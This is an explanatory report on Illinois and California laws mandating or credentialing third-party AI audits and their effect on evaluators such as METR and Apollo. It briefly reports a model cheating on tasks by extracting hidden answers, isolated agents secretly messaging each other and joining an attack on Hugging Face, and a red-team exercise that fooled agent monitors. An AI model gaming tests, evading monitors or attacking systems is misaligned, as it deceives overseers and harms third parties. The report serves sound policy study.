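# Do mandatory third-party AI audits create independent auditors or displace them?

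## What is independent AI auditing, and who does it now?

An independent AI audit is a check of an AI company, or one of its systems, by people outside the company. Most attention falls on frontier developers, the few firms (among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, some of these firms have let outside groups test models before release, mostly voluntarily and on privately negotiated terms. Governments have started to introduce audit mandates, which are legal duties to obtain an audit. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require the largest developers to commission an outside audit every year from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, and California offers AI auditors a voluntary state credential. Whether a mandate creates capable,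 independent auditors or displaces existing ones depends a good deal on who the existing auditors are and what "independent" means in their case.

### Four kinds of checking

Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the American civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, that writers on AI use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" almost interchangeably. The words refer to quite different jobs, and a law can require one without requiring the others.

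In a third-party audit, strictly defined, an outside organisation checks a company against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. In a compliance audit, the criteria come from a law or from the company's own published safety framework. Bogen gives the example of an auditor verifying that a firm has set up the risk management system that the EU's AI Act requires for high-impact AI. Much of a compliance audit consists of reading documents and interviewing staff, and the auditor may never run the model.

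Model evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is roughly the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can finish half the time. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR scored the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it scored them as successes. METR called none of its figures robust and relied on other evidence to judge that the model had not reached the most dangerous category in OpenAI's framework.

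Red-teaming means trying to break or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model to test whether the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents would notice. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

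Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises working with about 1,300 transcripts. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An incident watchdog is a body whose regular business is collecting, investigating or publishing accounts of AI failures.

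METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with too little access for a proper evaluation and no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies.

### Five questions about independence

One common test of independence is whether the auditor has a contract with the client. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call auditors with such a contract "second-party" and those without one "third-party". They acknowledge that the distinction is blurry in practice. By their definition, an auditor whom a developer hires to satisfy the Illinois law is second-party, although people generally call these audits third-party.

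A single scale of independence hides too much, because an auditor can be financially independent of its client but tied to it in every other way. It helps to ask separately who chooses the auditor, who pays, who grants access, who controls publication, and what else the auditor sells to the client.

METR's funding is about as independent as an evaluator's can be, but OpenAI controlled much of METR's Hugging Face investigation. METR lives mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free computing from them, including roughly $400,000 worth in this investigation alone. OpenAI invited the investigators and set the dates they could look at. The agreed scope, as MINT Research notes, left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is arguably the part that matters most for the next model. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information,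 so METR stated at the top of its account whether the missing parts mattered. In OpenAI's favour, the company twice asked the team back to answer questions and fill gaps in the data.

The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were tighter. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and the company could legally block conclusions about risk based on non-public information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but still warns the public not to rely on the exercise as robust formal oversight. Such terms are ordinary. Sample contract clauses in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to get written approval before publishing and to keep the agreement's terms confidential.

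METR had won looser terms earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. No company had the right to approve the final text, but any of the four could have dropped out silently, and each could redact non-public facts about itself. METR says that it depends on good working relationships with these companies and that this affected its judgement calls, including how hard to resist a redaction. An evaluator that refuses the companies' money therefore still depends on them heavily, because if it studies only four or five companies, it needs their continued access about as much as a consultant needs fees.

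Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator that looks for scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own), does charge for its work. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks clients for fair market value, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, also argues for charging developers in *We are committed to transparency*, on the grounds that free work would subsidise private companies. The field has not agreed on which payment arrangement best protects independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline.

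The last of the five questions is the harder one for Apollo. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter. It took money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. A firm that evaluates a developer's agents while hoping to sell that developer a monitoring product has a reason to be lenient, whatever its rules on fees. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. No public evidence suggests that sales have influenced Apollo's findings, but the incentive is new and the safeguard has had little time to be tested.

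Technical work on auditing has moved fastest on access. An outside group that tests a model through its owner's interface normally has to show the owner its test questions, and owners almost never hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that presses for outside audits (Fortune, 2026). That August, AVERI, Google and several partners found a way around the access problem by testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of hardware that hides its contents from both sides. The questions were unused ones from a safety test suite that belongs to MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. Each party approved the code in advance, and the test kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI.

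In the pilot, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the hardware. AVERI then graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, while the public got a description of the method but no score. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts computing credits from Google DeepMind and other developers. Its independence was therefore well protected on the test questions and money. For auditing on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies pay for the audit but do not choose the auditor.

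Closer access can also weaken auditors' independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside his company with the right to publish. Redactions would be allowed, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable. Krywko put the idea to two sceptics in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agreed that auditors need access to people more than documents, but expected embedded evaluators to become friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

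### Who does the work now

The nonprofits are small. METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, plus leadership and policy staff. Its donors include the Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR must compete with the frontier laboratories for staff while taking none of their money. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, mostly builds tools that others use to monitor and test AI systems. Anthropic used them on its Claude 4 models, so Transluce is partly a supplier to the companies whose models it studies.

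Among specialist firms, Apollo Research is the clearest case of growth without a mandate. It now has an office in San Francisco, and *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) set out plans for another in Washington. Serious scrutiny of one developer can occupy a whole team for months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, which Apollo published in November 2026, describes a project in which six evaluators spent four months examining the training, testing and internal use of models at OpenAI. By comparison, METR spent six days on the Hugging Face case.

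Accounting and consulting firms have thousands of staff who already check companies' controls against written rules, which the specialists lack. This makes them natural candidates for compliance audits, but much less obvious ones for testing a frontier model. The large firms also sell tax, consulting and technology services, so concerns about what else an auditor sells apply most strongly to them. Standards and testing bodies offer related services. For example, BSI, the British standards body, checks clients' algorithms, models and datasets against published technical standards.

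Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on the companies they evaluate for money, but they are less independent of those companies when it comes to access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes its tests as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. Singapore's institute tested Gemini on its own private questions in the same August pilot as AVERI.

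In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine inspection regimes in high-risk industries. They concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most sensitive model tests, which require access to the model's internals, and that private auditors under public oversight could handle governance and security audits. They roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for the public share of this work.

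The market is much bigger than these names. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in British AI assurance, the business of measuring and vouching for AI systems. They produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, the value of their output minus what they bought in) in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people. The average company had 24 people and just under £2 million of gross value added.

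Few of the 524 firms could examine a frontier developer. The government says third-party firms are a small part of the total, and the same document gives a separate figure of 161 for "UK-based assurance firms". Providers report trouble finding people who understand machine learning, law and governance. Clients withhold information about their systems, often for commercial reasons, and the technical standards auditors would apply are still being developed. No body approved by the UK's national accreditation service yet certifies competence in AI assurance.

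Cost matters too. For one short investigation, METR received $400,000 of free credits from the company it was investigating. That is about a sixth of the average annual value added by a company in the British count. Chiodo's rule of thumb is that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which a firm of 24 people could not manage for OpenAI or Google.

### What would count as creating auditors, or displacing them

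Independent auditing capacity is the people, skills, access and money available for checks whose findings the audited company cannot steer. A mandate creates auditors if it increases that capacity. It displaces them, or crowds them out, if it causes existing independent checking to fall. Four measures distinguish creation from displacement, and they can move in different directions at once.

The number of auditors is the easiest measure to count and probably the least informative, judging by the 524. Skill is the ability to find real faults, which is a harder test than holding a certificate. Independence has to be checked against each of the five questions separately, since a law could take the choice of auditor away from the developer but leave the developer in charge of access.

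A mandate could also change how much checking companies allow voluntarily. In 2026, voluntary checks included the Hugging Face investigation, AVERI's pilot, Apollo's months inside OpenAI, and METR's study of four developers, which METR tentatively plans to repeat. None of these depended on the Illinois mandate, which does not apply until 2028. If developers responded to it by hiring a compliance auditor and no longer inviting such checks, the number of auditors could rise while the most thorough checks disappeared. That loss would be hard to see because companies do not announce the tests they decline. Under the silent exit clause in METR's study, a developer could have withdrawn without the public ever learning of it.

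Voluntary checking could also decline without a law displacing it. Donors could stop funding METR, or a developer could stop giving auditors access after an embarrassing finding. Showing that a requirement caused the decline takes a comparison, such as with similar firms not subject to it or with the same firms before it took effect.

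## What do the new laws require, and who may do the audits?

Illinois and California have gone further on AI auditing than other US states. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but no Illinois official will decide who is qualified. California will register AI auditors and give the most expert a state credential, though its laws don't require any developer to hire them.

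### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois audit requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company manages catastrophic risks. Illinois adopted their definitions and thresholds almost unchanged, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and added the audit.

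Only large frontier developers need an audit. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

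Sources differ on what the audits cover. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes third-party audits of AI models, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* mentions inspections of AI systems. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly audit of the developer's compliance, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also describes a compliance audit.

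The statute supports the compliance reading. The developer must hire a third party for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to write a framework, follow it, review it yearly, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from models it uses internally, and avoid misleading statements. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls, but is not required to run a model.

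The scope of an audit therefore depends heavily on what the developer has promised. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors, but the act itself sets no thresholds. If a framework commits the developer to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor has to check that the tests took place, but the auditor has no mandate to object if the framework sets the danger threshold far too high.

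The audit does not cover the duty to report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because both are elsewhere in the act. However, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents. After an episode like the attack on Hugging Face, an Illinois auditor could therefore check whether the developer had followed its own written procedure, but not whether it had notified the state on time.

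### Who may audit in Illinois, and on what terms

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing that phrase refers to a published body of rules, which AI safety doesn't have yet. Auditors must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of frontier models. No official checks their competence in advance. The developer chooses its auditor and would have to defend the choice only if the Attorney General went to court.

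The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any that the staff involved have.

Under the Illinois act, the only tie to a developer that disqualifies an auditor is a financial interest. Auditors may have to disclose research ties, but those ties do not bar METR, which has tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, or Apollo, which spent months working within OpenAI. The act does not define "financial interest". An ordinary reading covers shares, loans and stakes in profits, but probably not a joint research project. Ties that involve money are harder to classify. METR gets free computing from the companies it studies, and Apollo hopes to sell them monitoring tools. Neither looks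 much like an ownership stake, but a court could take a broader view.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. Once the developer receives the finished report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the developer must describe and justify them. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions, so nobody outside the developer and its auditor has a right to the full text.

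These terms are still better than much of what evaluators have negotiated for themselves. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, whereas an Illinois developer cannot suppress a report because it dislikes the conclusions. However, the duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, so a developer that expects a bad one could dismiss the auditor beforehand and hire another. The act does not require it to disclose the change.

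A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The $1 million maximum is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue at which the law applies to a company. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a published audit report could provide evidence for a case. This makes honest auditing matter more, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks and to prefer lenient auditors.

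The act does not license auditors or penalise them, and it creates no body that could discipline them for a careless report. Illinois will publish a list of large developers and charge them for the cost of running the act, but it will not keep a register of their auditors.

### How California will regulate auditors

California enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026, and both focus more on auditors than on developers. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluation that only measures what a model can do is not covered. METR's time-horizon estimates and Apollo's tests for scheming do not assess such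 controls, so neither group should need to register to continue them.

Registration is easy and involves no examination. An applicant supplies its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard procedure. The state must announce that registration is not an endorsement.

The stricter rules apply once an auditor is working. It may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the audited matter in the previous 12 months. It must tell the client what it could not assess and keep its records for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove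 an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

Earlier versions of the bill would have stopped an auditor from accepting employment with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law bans job-seeking only while the audit is under way. In August 2025 the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gave the agency's estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

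Licensed accountants must register like other auditors, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting requirements if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the state accountancy board investigates. This arrangement makes sense because accountants already have a disciplinary system, but it gives established firms a head start over specialists who must build their compliance from nothing.

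SB 813 adds a voluntary credential above basic registration. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state may designate an auditor as an Independent Verification Organization (IVO) if it has shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the right measures. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether it depends on the company it assesses for its operations or management. An IVO may charge market rates but, as in Illinois, its pay cannot depend on its findings. It must report each year on its methods and on any changes in funding that bear on its independence. The law states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit.

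Developers might still buy audits if these protected them in court, as early versions of SB 813 would have done. In one version, certification by a state-approved private body was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to overturn. Legislators then removed this protection. Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers therefore lose their strongest reason to pay for an audit voluntarily, along with their strongest reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

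Nine days after the signing, California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought some of the dates forward. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported that less than a week before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown in frontier development, with the backing of the heads of several rivals.

| Date | Illinois | California |
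|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 315 takes effect; large developers must file disclosure statements | |
| 1 May 2027 | | Criteria for IVOs due (1 January 2028 under SB 813) |
| 1 December 2027 | | Register of auditors due (1 January 2029 under AB 1405) |
| 1 January 2028 | Duty to hire an auditor begins | |
| 1 January 2029 | | Ban on unregistered auditors begins |

A governor can make state agencies move faster but cannot change a statute, so California's ban on unregistered auditors still takes effect in 2029. Illinois developers will need audits throughout 2028, while auditors can still work in California without registering.

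It is unclear whether the California rules will apply to audits required by Illinois. Most frontier developers are Californian companies, and the framework an Illinois auditor checks will often be the one that SB 53 already requires in California, so an audit of it could count as a covered AI audit. But AB 1405 exempts audits required under any other statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates", a phrase that could refer to several different days. If the California rules do apply, they would fill some of the gaps in the Illinois law, since an auditor in San Francisco would answer to a regulator and face a broader conflict-of-interest rule.

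### Which existing auditors could do the work

Accounting firms fit the wording of the Illinois act well, because the audit report must assess internal controls and auditors can show competence through experience contracting with frontier safety specialists. An accounting firm might sign the report and pay a group like Apollo to do the technical parts. BSI could take a similar role if it could show the same experience.

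METR has the technical knowledge but would be an awkward fit. Its small technical staff would have to put aside other work to examine governance documents, and it has no tradition of auditing to professional standards. The act allows payment but does not require it, so METR could audit for free. Legal access to a developer's materials would also partly resolve METR's earlier complaint that it had seen too little to call its work an audit.

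The two states differ more sharply for Apollo. Its rule against fees that depend on results already matches both laws, but its monitoring products could disqualify it in California. An auditor there may not evaluate a control that it designed or operated for the client, and a sales relationship might itself impair the auditor's independence. The products would probably not disqualify Apollo in Illinois, where only a financial interest counts.

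California's ban on auditors evaluating their own work could also affect groups that sell nothing, because it extends to an "assessment" that the auditor carried out for the client. A group that ran the safety tests a developer relies on could not then conduct a covered audit of that testing. Evaluators would have to choose, for each client, between testing models and auditing compliance. This separation is good practice in a large profession, but in a field with a few dozen qualified people, each evaluator who becomes a developer's compliance auditor may no longer be available to test that developer's models.

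The IVO credential suits specialist evaluators better. SB 813 allows nonprofits and universities to be auditors, and IVOs do not have to perform compliance audits, so METR, Apollo or a university laboratory could apply based on its technical work. The criterion on operational dependence could be an obstacle, because a strict official might ask how METR would operate without free computing from the companies it assesses. Developers have no duty to hire IVOs, so the credential's value depends for now on reputation, or on another law that makes it compulsory.

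### Audit duties that legislators dropped or have yet to pass

The Newsom order asked for advice on whether every large developer should host designated IVOs inside its laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations, much as Amodei had proposed for outside evaluators that month. It also raised the idea of IVOs verifying developers' safety frameworks and the "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model. Newsom had turned down a stricter bill two years before, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of it.

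In November, the Newsom administration recommended that California set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who works on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills from the recommendations (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). He planned another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said that he wants independent verification written into law. California could soon have both qualified auditors and a legal duty to hire them,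 but at the start of December the bills had not passed.

Legislators often drop audit requirements from AI bills. New York legislators removed one from an early version of the RAISE Act, and Latham & Watkins finds nothing like the Illinois audit in the current law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted in July that California legislators had proposed several audit requirements and enacted none. At the start of the summer, SB 813 itself would have created a state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. The enacted version has no commission, and the agency is to draw on standards that others have written.

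A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further than Illinois by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports it and OpenAI supports a narrower version, according to an Axios story reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Both companies endorsed the two California bills, OpenAI after a late change of position. Neither California bill makes them buy anything, so their different positions on the Massachusetts bill are better evidence of how much outside testing each would accept as a legal duty.

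In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to develop the system by trial and error first. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, Amodei was calling for mandatory tests by a qualified third party for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the power to block a release. Anthropic would define independence much as Illinois does, requiring that the evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and that the individual reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the evaluator in Anthropic's proposal would give its own view of the risks, comment on whether the developer's redactions were justified, and publish the review itself.

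OpenAI also asks for federal rules in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which lists independent oversight among the strengths that frontier safety governance should reflect and warns against unnecessary barriers for startups and researchers. Trade associations are more hostile. They opposed SB 813, which AI safety groups supported and a group called Fathom sponsored. Groups split similarly over AB 1405 in 2025, when Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai supported the bill and industry groups such as TechCA opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

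Some civil-society groups think the basic arrangement is wrong. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that outside assessments of AI now come from vendors the companies select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted a similar system. In both states, the developer picks the auditor and usually pays.

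Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill in Congress in July, but it had not passed two months later. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" in the states and possibly in Congress. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit only if the state recognised it as equivalent. To qualify, the law would have to require third-party audits that cover both incident reporting and risk assessment, which is more than Illinois requires of its own auditors.

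The White House has shown little interest in compulsory private audits. Pritzker, a political opponent, quotes President Trump as saying that the only guardrails AI needs are "a strong and smart president". The administration does have a process for agreeing safety measures with AI companies, but Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many of its details are confidential. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the federal Executive Order 14409, argues that the public should have evidence anyone can verify, rather than having to accept AI's outputs on faith in institutions.

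Another option is for the government to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule's effect would depend on CAISI having enough staff to keep up. The framework also relied on private assessors, whose industry would have to start from scratch. The institute argued that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

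That case looked weaker by November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, now called CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A government tester does not need a developer's fees, but politicians can still press it for a particular answer.

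## Why might a requirement create independent auditors, and why might it drive them out?

Companies probably buy too few audits when the law doesn't require them. An audit is partly a public good, because the company pays but its customers, its lenders and the public share the benefit. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, give this as the likely reason why many countries make audits compulsory, although theory also predicts that companies would choose some audits without a law. Both points hold for frontier AI. Outsiders see much less of the leading developers than the public might want, yet OpenAI let Apollo's evaluators in without any legal duty to do so. An audit mandate could therefore add to the checking that already happens or replace it.

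Economists and AI policy writers have described ways an audit requirement could create independent auditors and ways it could drive them out. Each depends on an assumption that may turn out false and implies something people can look for around the start of the Illinois audits in 2028.

### How a requirement could create auditors

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers decide whether to invite or commission outside evaluators. An evaluator hiring staff today therefore cannot know whether any developer will want them next year. A law that requires a handful of companies to buy an audit every year removes much of that risk. Evaluators can hire before they have contracts, universities can start courses, and graduates can plan careers in the field.

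In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make outside assessment compulsory, but exempt any developer that searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. This would have spared developers a duty they couldn't meet while keeping the prospect of a market for new evaluators. However, the exemption would also have rewarded developers for not searching very hard.

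The argument depends on demand lasting and on developers having to pay for skilled audits rather than a formal sign-off. If it is right, auditors will hire and train people during 2027, including some from outside the existing pool. Accounting firms merely advertising AI services would be much weaker evidence.

James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, think history supports the mandate. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), they cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when electricity was burning down buildings. They also cite the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which built up the profession that audits public companies. The securities laws are the closer precedent, since no statute started Underwriters Laboratories. The Malackowskis describe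 a sequence in which someone devises a way to measure a technology and a profession then forms around the measurement. Illinois departs from that sequence by ordering the audits before anyone has agreed on the measurement.

A compulsory audit gives auditors a reason to agree on common standards. Each evaluator now negotiates its own confidential contract with each developer, which makes evaluations hard to compare. If several auditors do the same job every year under a statute that refers to generally accepted standards, somebody will have to write those standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, says standard contract terms should make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors. It also argues that standards bodies take years to update their rules while AI capabilities change within months, so a rigid checklist could miss the real risks.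 The benefit therefore depends on auditors sharing what they learn and revising the standards quickly. One good measure of audit quality, which the paper suggests, is whether two auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

A law may help independent auditors most by giving them access. Outside evaluators need a developer's permission, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. A statute makes access a right, but that right has to cover what evaluators need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that auditors also need data and computing power, because more extensive testing gives more confidence in the findings. The Illinois act entitles auditors to the materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit, which may well not include computing power for independent tests.

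People who test models without an invitation gain nothing from the Illinois right. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that they can lose their accounts or face legal threats. An audit report would be good evidence that the right works if it drew on something a developer had refused to show METR or Apollo.

### How a requirement could drive them out

A requirement could drive out independent auditors because developers have limited money, staff time and patience for outsiders. If the law demands a compliance audit and an accounting firm offers one for a modest fee, that satisfies the developer's lawyers, and a long study like Apollo's at OpenAI becomes an optional extra that someone has to justify in the budget. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) make the fullest version of this argument in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, which discusses the EU's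 Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, two laws that regulate online platforms. They warn that ambitious research on auditing algorithms could succumb to the "standardising grip of traditional auditors" or lose its substance in subcontracts and tight timetables.

A requirement could also reduce the access that companies grant at their discretion. Researchers and civil-society groups depend on companies choosing to let them in, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues observe in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024), and the EU's AI Act gives them no right to data or models. A developer that has opened its files to a statutory auditor could use that as an excuse to turn everyone else away.

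Both arguments assume that developers see the statutory audit as a substitute for voluntary work, and they may not. Before release, a developer wants to know whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, which it can learn from testing the model but not from a review of its paperwork. If developers do substitute one for the other, voluntary evaluations should become fewer or shorter at the companies the law covers, but not at developers below the $500 million threshold. Online platforms offer an early comparison (see "What happened where audits of algorithms are already compulsory?").

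Outsiders can also learn something about a company from its choice to be audited. Clive Lennox, writing for ISCA, a Singapore accountancy body, gives the example of two companies, A and B. If only A chooses an audit, a lender may infer that A is more trustworthy. The lender can't infer this from A's audit if the law requires both companies to buy one. Lennox and Pittman tested the idea on British private companies in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (see "What happened when companies were required to buy financial audits?").

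If being audited no longer signals that an AI developer is careful, careful developers would lose one reason to invite outside evaluators. They could still stand out by accepting a tougher audit than the law requires, so the loss matters most if customers and journalists cannot tell a mandatory audit from a demanding voluntary one. In that case, developers would probably gradually stop advertising their outside evaluations.

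An older worry is that companies will shop for a lenient auditor. Economists call an audit a credence good because its buyers and readers cannot easily judge its quality. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same term to the capabilities of AI models, which customers cannot assess directly and so judge by benchmark scores. A mandate brings in companies that never wanted an audit and so have a strong incentive to choose an easy one.

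In the classic theory, reputation should stop an auditor from favoring a client, because an auditor with many clients will not risk its name for one. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the conditions under which this fails: when nobody can reliably observe bad audits, when one client pays a large part of the fees, or when the auditor also earns consulting fees. An auditor of frontier developers could easily meet all three conditions. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient in the hope of another contract, though they also expect them to adapt their capacity more easily than auditors appointed by a public body. A developer changing auditors soon after a critical report would be a telltale sign of this problem. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested taking the choice of auditor away from the company (see "Does it help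 if the audited company does not choose or pay the auditor?").

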